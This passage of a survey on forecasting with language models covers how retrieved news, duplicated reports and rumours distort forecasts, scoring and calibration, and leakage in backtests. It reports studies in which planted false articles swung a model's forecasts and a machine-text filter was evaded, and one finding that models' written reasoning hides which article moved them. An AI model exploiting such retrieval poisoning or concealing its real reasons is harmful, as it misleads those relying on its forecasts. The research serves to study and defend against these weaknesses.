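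*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a similar jump in a forecast by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. After one search, the model put the chance at 5%, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It then opened a web page, noted that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and raised its estimate to 65%. The estimate stayed there through seven more steps. The model did not consider until its final answer that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw. It then lowered the chance to 28%. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of all five was 57%. The question resolved "no".

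In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that models respond too little to news. They made 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news items, and asked six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters for a forecast before and after seeing each item. They compared each model's change with the change in the Metaculus users' combined forecast, because the eventual outcome doesn't show how far one piece of news should have moved a forecast.

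The best model's forecast moved in the same direction as the human forecast (up, down or not at all) in 35% of cases. The method may partly explain this poor result. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they could change a forecast only in steps of about ten points, while even a tiny change in the human forecast counted as a move. When Yuan and colleagues asked only for the direction, the model based on Llama 8B matched the human direction in 49% of cases, up from 34%.

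They also gave three of the models every news item since the first forecast instead of just the latest:

| Model | Agreement on direction, latest item only | Agreement on direction, full sequence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 25% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 7B | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 34% | 30% |

The full sequence did not consistently improve the forecasts, and the two larger models did slightly worse with it. They more often changed their forecasts when the human forecast had stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models gave every item equal weight, whereas people give less weight to older news. This is compatible with Karkar and Chopra's example, because a model can give all its articles equal weight and still give them too much weight relative to the longer record.

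### Rumours

Karkar and Chopra's example of a rumour is the question about tariffs on China, where news raised the forecast from 12% to 42%, but it is weak evidence. According to their main text, the model switched to "yes" after reading headlines from late April and May that called a rise to 150% "likely". But in the published answer, the model stays with "no" and refers to increases that news outlets had reported as already made. The question also dates from 11 April, so headlines from May should not have been in the prompt.

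A model can make its forecast worse by treating a rumour as an announcement. Suppose a minister has a 4% chance of resigning this month, before a newspaper quotes unnamed colleagues who say the minister will go. Such stories come before 60% of resignations, but also appear in 10% of the months without one. In 1,000 such months there would be 40 resignations, 24 of them after a story, and 96 stories with no resignation. The chance of a resignation after a story is therefore 24 / (24 + 96) = 20%. If the model answered 90% instead of 20%, its expected Brier score would be worse by (0.90 − 0.20)² = 0.49.

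Models discount second-hand claims only slightly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared statements introduced by "Someone said that" with the same statements introduced as something the model had learned. Across seven model set-ups, the hearsay versions changed the forecast about 5–25% less.

Telling a model how reliable a source is may not help much either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), models answered four-option questions after a hint from a source with a stated accuracy. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the correct weight for each accuracy. When the stated accuracy went from 5% to 95%, the weight given to the hint, measured in log-odds, rose by about a quarter of the correct amount for a Qwen model and about 7% of it for a Gemma model. Both models also moved towards hints from a source that was no better than chance.

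### A term that changes its meaning

Without news, a model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and gave a 58% chance that applications would open in March. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. With these in the prompt, the model concluded that the question was probably about the trucking show. Registration for the show opens months before the event in March, so the model lowered its forecast to 35%. The answer was "yes", so the score worsened from 0.176 to 0.423.

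The model wrote that "applications" was an odd word for registering at a trade show, but it listed this as one of its reasons for "no" rather than as a sign that it had the wrong event.

Doubt about the question's meaning should have changed the forecast less. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the question is about the academic programme, and the chance of "yes" is 58% for the programme and 10% for the trucking show. The forecast should then be 0.8 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 48%. A forecast of 35% would be right only if the two meanings were about equally likely.

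The amount of press each meaning gets is weak evidence of which one the person asking had in mind. Karkar and Chopra searched with only the text of the question, and their prompt contained no background that could have shown which meaning was intended. Systems that search with a question's background and resolution rules should mistake the meaning less often.

### Several articles from one report

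News agencies sell the same story to many newspapers, so a search can return one report several times. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, or odds of 1 to 4. An agency then reports that it will happen, and such a report is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not. Three newspapers print the report.

| Forecaster | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
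| Before reading the news | 1 : 4 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Counts the report once | 1 × 4 : 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Counts three independent reports | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 : 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

The correct forecast is 50%. Counting the report three times worsens the expected Brier score by (0.94 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.19, while ignoring the news worsens it by only (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.09.

Repeated reports are common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The real share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the articles that could have matched. Agency stories were the most common kind of copy, followed by articles shared between newspapers with the same owner.

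Metales and colleagues then asked models whether claims about invented people were true. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from different outlets. For Microsoft's phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance with 80 claims, but it reached 100% when the three reports were worded differently. Newspapers often reword agency stories, so different wording doesn't show that reporters worked separately.

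By contrast, *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models strongly discount exact repetitions. The two results may differ because Metales and colleagues attributed their copies to different outlets. When all three copies were attributed to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims.

Two articles can also share a source and still each add information, as when two reporters interview the same official. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested newer models on made-up cases with exact answers. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how closely the errors of reports from one source were correlated. The next table shows how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the correct probability starting from 50%.

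| Correlation between errors | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.0 | 86% | 3.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% | 2.2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% | 2.9 |

Haiku counted three copies of a report as almost three separate reports. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right at every level. Both reasoned before answering, while Haiku had reasoning switched off, so the difference may come from reasoning rather than from the models. The prompt also gave them every number they needed, whereas a forecaster reading real news has to guess which articles share a source.

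### More articles, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, found that genuine news made small models' forecasts worse on average. They tested a system based on the 2024 design by Halawi and colleagues, using 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench and a collection of 17.4 million news articles. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B as the model, the Brier score worsened from 0.159 without news to 0.250 with it. With Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, it worsened from 0.192 to 0.226.

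News worsened Qwen's Brier score mostly by raising forecasts that were already too high on average. Only 15% of the questions resolved "yes", but Qwen's average forecast was 33% without news and 49% with it. A Brier score is the variance of the errors plus the square of the average error. The squared average error rose from 0.18² = 0.032 to 0.34² = 0.116, which accounts for 0.083 of the 0.091 increase. The articles contained some useful information, since the model became slightly better at ranking likelier events above less likely ones. But people write articles about things that might happen, and Qwen seems to have raised its forecasts simply because events were covered.

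Lu and Zhang then had a model write false articles supporting "yes" and added them to the collection. One article per question raised the average forecast by 13 points. It also moved 56% of the forecasts that had been below 50% to above 50%, and ten articles moved 89%. Some of these forecasts would have crossed 50% anyway, since about 12% did when the researchers reran the system without changes. Adding five balanced articles moved 30% across. Five false articles raised the forecast that the cryptocurrency company Tether would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%. It made no difference whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site.

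False articles supporting "no" improved Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.217 because its forecasts were already too high. Despite its title, the study does not isolate the effect of repetition, because each new article added more false detail as well as another apparent source, and Lu and Zhang did not compare copies of one article with separately written ones.

A model's stated reasons don't always show which article changed its forecast. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed articles from the prompts of an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where this had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. With fabricated evidence, the written reasoning failed to show the evidence's influence in only 2.9% of cases.

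### Older and newer models

Karkar and Chopra, Lu and Zhang, Yuan et al., and Metales et al. all tested models that newer versions have since replaced. Yuan et al. and Lu and Zhang also tested only small models, so the size of the harm they measured may not be the same for today's leading models.

In *ForecastGym*, a benchmark from November 2026, all five models did better with retrieved articles. Their average Brier score was 0.273 without articles and 0.221 with them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that retrieval brought stated probabilities closer to observed frequencies for seven of eight models, and that models that read more pages per question gained more.

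These are averages, so they can hide questions on which news made the forecast worse. The tests of single errors suggest that some weaknesses remain. Murphy's example comes from a 2026 model, and Claude Haiku 5.5 counted copies as separate reports in a test from autumn 2026.

### Remedies

| Remedy | Tested by | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that stresses how rarely events happen, with fewer and more relevant articles | Lu and Zhang | Qwen2.5 7B | Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184 |
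| A separate forecast from each article, then the median | Lu and Zhang | Qwen2.5 7B | Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222 |
| Only articles from the 2,000 most frequent publishers | Lu and Zhang | Qwen2.5 7B | Brier score almost unchanged at 0.248; blocked false articles from unknown sites |
| One article from each group of copies | Metales and colleagues | Llama 3.2, phi4, Gemini 2.5 | Accepted false claims fell by 10–24 points, accepted true ones by up to 4 |
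| Running summary of the evidence with a probability | Murphy | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Brier score on market questions improved from about 0.045 to 0.025 |
| Instruction to count each source once | Shao and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Expected Brier score improved by 0.030 for copies, worsened by 0.030 for independent reports |

None of Lu and Zhang's remedies brought Qwen back to the 0.159 it scored without news. The cautious prompt made false articles more effective, because its stricter filter discarded more genuine articles than false ones. Taking the median of separate forecasts almost cancelled the effect of one false article, but five could outweigh the rest. The publisher list failed when a false article carried the name of a listed publisher. A filter for machine-written text caught every false article at first, but only 31% after the researchers had the model writing them choose its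 words more randomly.

Removing copies works only if software can recognise them. The usual method, which compares runs of words, found 92% of lightly edited copies but none that a language model had reworded. Metales and colleagues therefore checked whether a later article mentioned any new names, dates or figures. This caught about 90% of the copies that phi4 had reworded, but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

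After each search, Murphy's running summary has the model write down its current probability, the evidence for and against, and any open questions. The summary also helped Gemini 3 Flash but not GPT-5.4, and Murphy could not determine why. The prompts in this test included the market price, so the gain might be different without it.

Murphy also tried replacing the model's own judgement with an explicit Bayes' rule calculation. A model rated how well each search result fitted "yes" and "no", and software combined the ratings. The best version gave each result only 35% of its full weight to allow for overlapping evidence. In the example with three newspapers, a weight of one third would give exactly the right answer. This version still did worse than the running summary, scoring about 0.117 on 80 questions compared with 0.088.

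An instruction to count each source once can worsen the forecasts of a model that already weighs its sources correctly. It worsened Claude Opus 5.5's expected score by 0.044 when the reports were independent and did not improve it when they were copies. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note saying that copies add no information but other reports from the same source may. This note barely harmed any of the four commercial models, but it improved Haiku's score on copies by only 0.003.

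## Scoring probabilities and measuring calibration

Most tests of forecasting models rank them by Brier score. Such a ranking is useful only if forecasters score best by stating what they believe, which isn't true of some scores that look reasonable.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but states *f*. The expected Brier score is

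*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the average amount that stating *f* instead of *p* adds to the score, and it is zero only when *f* = *p*, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating *p*. A score with this property is called a *strictly proper scoring rule*.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because forecasters can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% but only 0.30 for forecasting 100%. Accuracy isn't strictly proper either, since forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

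The *logarithmic score* is strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Some authors drop the minus sign, so that a higher score is better. The expected penalty is −*p* ln *f* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*). Its slope, (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*) − *p*/*f*, is negative when *f* is below *p* and positive when *f* is above it, so the minimum is again at *f* = *p*.

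The two scores differ in how they treat errors. The next table assumes a true chance of 70%.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 0.300 | infinite |

If an event's true probability is 70%, forecasts of 50% and 90% have equally bad expected Brier scores because both are 20 points off. The logarithmic score penalises the overconfident 90% forecast more on average, and a single 0% forecast for an event that happens makes a forecaster's total score infinitely bad.

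The Brier score also gives little credit for skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the 5% questions perfectly but says 50% on the rest scores 0.125. One who says 5% on every rare event but improves their Brier score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 overall and looks clearly better. Under the logarithmic score, the two get almost the same result, 0.347 and 0.338, if the second forecaster's improvement comes from calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%.

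A proper score can stop being proper when forecasters are compared by their median score instead of their mean. If most questions resolve "no", a forecaster can get a perfect median Brier score of zero by answering 0% every time. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) compares a Brier score of 0.0225 for a group of experts with 0.135 for OpenAI's o3, but the experts' figure is a median and o3's is a mean. The experts' mean was 0.157, on a smaller set of questions, so the comparison doesn't show who forecast better.

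### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score can be poor because the stated probabilities don't match how often events happen, because they don't distinguish events that happen from those that don't, or because the questions are hard. Grouping the questions by stated probability separates these causes. For group *k*, let *w* be its share of all questions, *f* the stated probability, and *o* the frequency of "yes" outcomes. Let *b*, the *base rate*, be the frequency of "yes" outcomes over all the questions.

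Within a group, a share *o* of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, so the identity for the expected Brier score applies with *o* in place of *p*. The group's average score is therefore (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The next step is to average *o*(1 − *o*) over the groups. The average of *o* is *b*, and the average of *o*² is *b*² plus the variance of *o*. So the average of *o*(1 − *o*) is *b*(1 − *b*) minus that variance, and

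**Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)**

The first term is *miscalibration*, the second is *discrimination*, and the third is *base-rate uncertainty*, which depends only on the questions. Discrimination has a minus sign because more of it improves the score.

Suppose three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 33 resolve "yes", the same share as in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.221. The first forecaster says 33% every time. The second says 10% on 50 questions, of which 5 resolve "yes", and 56% on the other 50, of which 28 do. The third divides the questions the same way but says 2% and 80%.

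| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.221 | 0.634 |
| 10% and 56% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.168 | 0.506 |
| 2% and 80% | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.200 | 0.621 |

The forecaster who says 2% and 80% is badly overconfident, yet scores better than the perfectly calibrated one who always says 33%. The overconfident forecaster also does better on the logarithmic score, but only slightly.

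### Calibrated forecasts that say little

This split also explains the three results for the coin-toss series after four games. Base-rate uncertainty is 0.25 in each case.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the series score | 0 | 0.102 | 0.148 |
| Averages over possible scores | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Invents a score | 0.102 | 0 | 0.352 |

A model without current information can be perfectly calibrated by averaging over the possible current situations, but it can't distinguish a series that team A leads from one that A trails. Calibration therefore doesn't show whether a model has current information. According to Xu and colleagues, probabilistic forecasting aims to be as sharp as possible (narrow and confident) while staying calibrated.

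*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six Claude and Qwen models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without giving them news, search or prices. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. That baseline is hard to beat because nobody could have known the exact base rate in advance.

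They also split the score for Claude Opus:

| | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Discrimination | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |

Opus scored better on the later questions even though its discrimination, or how well it separated events that happened from events that didn't, was worse. Its calibration improved, and the outcomes were less evenly divided, which made a good score easier to get. The confidence intervals for miscalibration and discrimination overlap between the two periods, so the changes in both could be partly chance. On the later questions, Opus was fairly well calibrated, but its discrimination removed only 16% of the base-rate uncertainty.

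The Claude models' errors also became more alike. The average correlation between two Claude models' penalties on the same question rose from 0.53 to 0.75. Li and colleagues think the models fell back on the same cautious forecasts for events they had not seen.

Rewarding calibration alone can favour the less useful forecast. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals meet to elect a pope, and forecasters estimate each cardinal's chance of being chosen. Giving every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. That forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the 10% forecasts came true, but has a better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

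### Calibration curves and calibration error

A *calibration curve* plots how often the answer was "yes" against the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. Because forecasters use many different probabilities, researchers usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plot one point for each bin.

*Expected calibration error* reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. In the 100-question example, forecasts of 2% and 80% have gaps of 8 and 24 points, so the error is 0.16. Putting both groups in one wide bin would give an average forecast of 41% and an observed frequency of 33%, lowering the error to 0.08, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but contain fewer questions, so their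 observed frequencies are noisier.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models without search on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Claude Opus 4.5 had a calibration error of 0.120 with ten bins. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who stated the same probabilities would show an error of about 0.06 by chance. Claude's top bin held only 20 forecasts, which averaged 95%, and 14 of them (70%) came true. The 95% confidence interval for that 70% runs from 48% to 85%, so Claude was probably overconfident in this bin, but by an uncertain amount.

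Brier scores are noisy too. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* simulated outcomes for 64 questions about AI, assuming the site's combined forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Nearly a quarter of the simulations gave a Brier score worse than 0.207, a score someone might mistake for a sign of weak forecasting.

### Evidence on overconfidence

Nel's models were all more confident than they were accurate. Confidence here means the probability a model gave to the answer it chose.

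| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 69% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74% | 64% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2 | 79% | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 65% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82% | 66% | 32% |

A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time when it was more than 90% confident. The prompt even included an instruction to be calibrated.

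Nel also published Brier scores and calibration errors for these models, but only Claude's appear reliable. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times and gave a number below 50% only once, so it was apparently reporting confidence in its answer. The other three models' answers have the same mismatch to a lesser degree. Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration is based on a comparison that uses GPT-5.2's faulty score.

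Claude's results by bin imply miscalibration of about 0.020 and discrimination of 0.034. Removing this miscalibration would have improved its Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.207. Its larger weakness was in distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

Models that receive news can also be overconfident. Lu gave twelve models 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024, along with news summaries. Forecasts below 10% were fairly well calibrated, but the models overestimated the probability of events they considered likely. GPT-4.1's forecasts were close to the observed frequencies up to about 70%, but above that they were much too confident. Events that Qwen3-32B forecast as almost certain happened about half the time.

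Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident depends on the prompt. When Lu asked for forecasts in the form of a fictional script, two Claude models became underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Bots in an early Metaculus tournament also gave probabilities closer to 50% than the professional forecasters did. All these models have been replaced, so it is safer to measure a current model's calibration than to assume it is overconfident.

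### Recalibration

A forecaster's past record can be used to correct later forecasts. The most common method, *Platt scaling*, converts a probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), adjusts them and converts them back:

*p*′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*A* + *B* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))]))

Software finds the values of *A* and *B* that give the best logarithmic score on resolved questions. Raising *A* raises every forecast. A value of *B* below 1 makes forecasts less extreme, and a value above 1 makes them more extreme.

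In the 100-question example, Platt scaling with *A* = −0.40 and *B* = 0.46 changes the overconfident forecaster's 2% forecasts to 10% and its 80% forecasts to 56%. Its score falls from 0.200 to 0.168, which matches the calibrated forecaster's score. Platt scaling can't help the forecaster who always says 33%, because it changes identical forecasts in the same way. Miscalibration is therefore often easy to correct, but better discrimination requires new information or better reasoning.

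Metaculus found that Platt scaling improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. The first improvement is half of what the overconfident forecaster in the example could achieve. An average of several forecasts can be too close to 50% when each forecast rests on different evidence, so recalibration may need to move the average further away, as it does in Alur and colleagues' system.

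The correction works only while new questions resemble the old ones. In Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of yes-or-no questions resolved "no", compared with 67% in spring 2026. A forecaster who had learned to say 20% every time would have scored 0.238 in the later tournament, worse than the 0.221 for saying 33%. A new model or search tool can also make an old correction wrong.

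### Capping extreme forecasts

Some bot makers limit forecasts to a range such as 2% to 98%. Under the logarithmic score, lowering a forecast from 99.9% to 98% worsens the score by 0.019 if the event happens and improves it by 3.0 if it doesn't. The cap improves the average score if more than about one in 157 of these forecasts is wrong. A bot that sometimes mistakes an open question for a settled one could easily be wrong that often.

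Another reason to cap forecasts is that some questions are resolved incorrectly. Paleka and colleagues assume that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a share η of questions resolves the wrong way. With these assumptions, the best lower limit on forecasts under the logarithmic score is 2η/(1 + 2η), and the best upper limit is 1 minus that. An error rate of 1% gives limits of about 2% and 98%, and an error rate of 5% gives about 9% and 91%. Capping improves the average score in this model by only 0.0002 and 0.005 respectively, because few forecasts are extreme.

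Limited evidence from tournaments suggests that capping forecasts improves scores. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* covered 39 developers after the autumn 2025 tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, capping correlated with tournament score at 0.48. But only 11 winners capped their forecasts, seven of the top 15 and four of the other 14. Developers who added a cap may also have been more careful in other ways.

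### Betting on one scenario

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but a contest rewards whoever scores best on one set of outcomes. When many questions depend on the same event, reporting other probabilities can give a forecaster a better chance of winning, as in the earlier example of a forecaster who picks an election winner and bases every other answer on that guess.

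Paleka and colleagues show how this works with a hidden coin flip. Every question has a two-thirds chance of "yes" if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. The honest forecast is 50%, but one competitor always says 67% and another always says 33%. The next table shows their expected logarithmic penalties per question.

| Forecast | Hidden coin lands heads | Hidden coin lands tails | Average |
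|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 33% | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best average score, but with enough questions it almost always comes second, because one of the other two scores higher whichever way the coin lands. The top model on a large leaderboard may therefore be the one that guessed correctly about a premise that many of the questions share. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models bet in this way, because their answers to related questions are often inconsistent.

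Asking more questions about the same event doesn't solve the problem. In the election example, a forecaster who guesses the winner correctly scores 0.09 on average. With 100 questions, a confidence interval that treats them as independent would run from about 0.04 to 0.14, well below the strategy's true expected score of 0.41. A tester can avoid this error by calculating the interval from whole groups of related questions.

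Metaculus reduces the influence of related questions by giving some of them a weight below 1. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, so that one election cannot determine every result.

### Missing and refused forecasts

Forecasters can also improve their average score by skipping hard questions. The forecaster who said 10% and 56% would score 0.090 instead of 0.168 by answering only the questions in the 10% group, without forecasting any better.

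Models skip questions for reasons other than strategy. In Lu's test, two DeepSeek models left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered, which Lu attributes to censorship in the company's service. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer to about 350 of 1,502 later questions. Li and colleagues therefore compared models only on questions that both had answered, which is fair for those questions but leaves out the ones a model failed to answer. On the shared questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.004 worse than Sonnet 4.5, with a confidence interval from 0.004 better to 0.011 worse.

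Tournaments can discourage skipping questions by ranking bots on total points. In spring 2026, Metaculus ranked bots by the sum of their peer scores. Two bots had average scores high enough for the top five, but they answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions and finished 41st and 21st. A bot can still gain by skipping questions on which it expects to do worse than average, because a skipped question adds zero, the same as an average forecast.

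Testers should report how many questions each model answered. They could also give a second score that counts each missing answer as a fixed forecast, such as 50%. The choice of forecast affects that score, so they should make it before seeing the outcomes.

### Mixing known and unknown current states

Pooling questions can hide whether a model had the correct current state. Suppose a model gives a team an 87.5% chance of winning each of 100 best-of-seven series in which every game is a coin toss. In 50 of them, the model has found the real score, a 3–1 lead, and the team wins 87.5% of the time. In the other 50, it has made up the 3–1 lead, and the team wins half the time. The calibration curve combines both groups, so it shows only that 87.5% forecasts come true about 69% of the time.

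Lowering every forecast to 69% halves the average loss from miscalibration, from 0.070 to 0.035. But it worsens the forecasts based on real scores, which needed no correction. Separating those forecasts from the rest and correcting only the rest would remove the whole loss.

Pooled results can show perfect calibration even when a model is miscalibrated on each group of questions. Consider a model that says 70% on every question, where the event happens 90% of the time if the model knows the current state and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If the two groups are the same size, the event happens 70% of the time overall, so the calibration curve shows no error. Forecasting 90% for the first group and 50% for the second would still improve the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17.

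A model may know more about some questions than others, even in a test designed to exclude known outcomes. Li and colleagues used the same dates for all their models, so 480 of the 1,152 later questions that Sonnet 4.6 answered had resolved before its January 2026 cutoff.

### A proposal for reporting scores

Tests could report scores separately by the age of the forecaster's information and by the time left until the outcome, though this is a proposal, not established practice. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they treated questions resolving weeks after a cutoff as equivalent to those resolving months after it.

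The earlier question of whether a share index will end above its level of a year ago shows why both matter. The next table gives the expected Brier scores and adds forecasters whose information is one or six months old.

| Age of latest information | Resolves in one week | Resolves in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.031 | 0.134 |
| 1 month | 0.072 | 0.145 |
| 6 months | 0.168 | 0.196 |
| 12 months | 0.250 | 0.250 |

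All these forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so their scores differ only because of discrimination. Month-old information more than doubles the expected score on a question that resolves in a week, but raises it by only 8% on one that resolves in six months. An average over both kinds of question would depend mostly on how many of each the test contained.

For a model without search, the age of information would be the time between its effective cutoff for the relevant kind of fact and the date of the forecast. For a model with search, it would be measured from the date of the latest fact it retrieved about the current state. The publication date of the newest article isn't enough, because a new article can repeat an old poll. If the age can't be established for some questions, the test could report them as a separate group.

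Each forecast also needs its own date. Suppose a market prices a coin toss at 50% beforehand and at 100% or 0% afterwards. Averaging the two prices gives 75% when the answer is "yes" and 25% when it is "no", so events with an average price of 75% always happen. The averages make the market look underconfident, although both prices were right when traders set them.

The groups would have to be broad, since dividing 300 questions into four equal groups leaves only 75 in each. For the forecaster who said 10% and 56%, the average over 75 questions would have a standard error of about 0.022. That is small enough to detect the difference between current and six-month-old information in the first column of the table, but not the difference between current and month-old information in the second.

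## How answers leak into tests on past events

Grouping forecasts by the age of a model's information only helps if the model has no newer information. Most of the tests described so far used questions about events whose outcomes were already public. In such tests, later information can reach a model in several ways.

In a *backtest*, the tester picks a past date, tries to give the forecaster only what people knew then, and scores the forecasts against known outcomes. In a *live test*, the forecaster answers before the outcome exists, so a question about next year's election can't be scored until after the election. A backtest can cover thousands of questions in a day, so developers use it to compare prompts and models. *Leakage* occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. It usually makes backtest scores better than the same forecaster's live scores would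 be.

### Questions that reveal their answers

In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 could include this question because her death in 2022 settled it as "no". It could not have been settled as "yes" by 2025, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore deduce the answer without knowing anything about her health.

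When a test includes only resolved questions, those with a deadline are often skewed toward "yes". Suppose that in January each of 100 ministers has a 40% chance of resigning by the end of the year, and there is a forecasting question about each one. By July, about 23 have resigned. A tester who collects the questions then uses only those 23, which all resolved "yes", because the rest are still open. The correct January forecast of 40% gets a Brier score of 0.36 on every question, while a model that always predicts resignation with certainty gets a perfect score of 0. The worse forecaster scores better even if no model infers anything from how the questions were selected.

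Paleka and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks included questions whose answers could be inferred from the fact that they had already resolved. Halawi and colleagues had kept questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and at least 3.8% of them had resolved early. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could have resolved that soon only if the answer was yes. In PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024. A tester can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

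Questions that software writes from news articles can also reveal their answers by being too specific. News reports describe things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have asked about beforehand. One question in Daily Oracle, the benchmark by Dai and colleagues, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Only someone who had read the report would think of asking this, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the benchmark's questions are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective.

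They also measured how much the wording of a question reveals its answer. They trained a small language model from 2021 on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without any articles. It reached up to 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle. The main text of the paper gives this figure for yes-or-no questions, but the appendix gives it for questions with four options, where guessing scores 25%. The same method reached only 55% on questions from Metaculus and 59% on questions from the prediction market Manifold.

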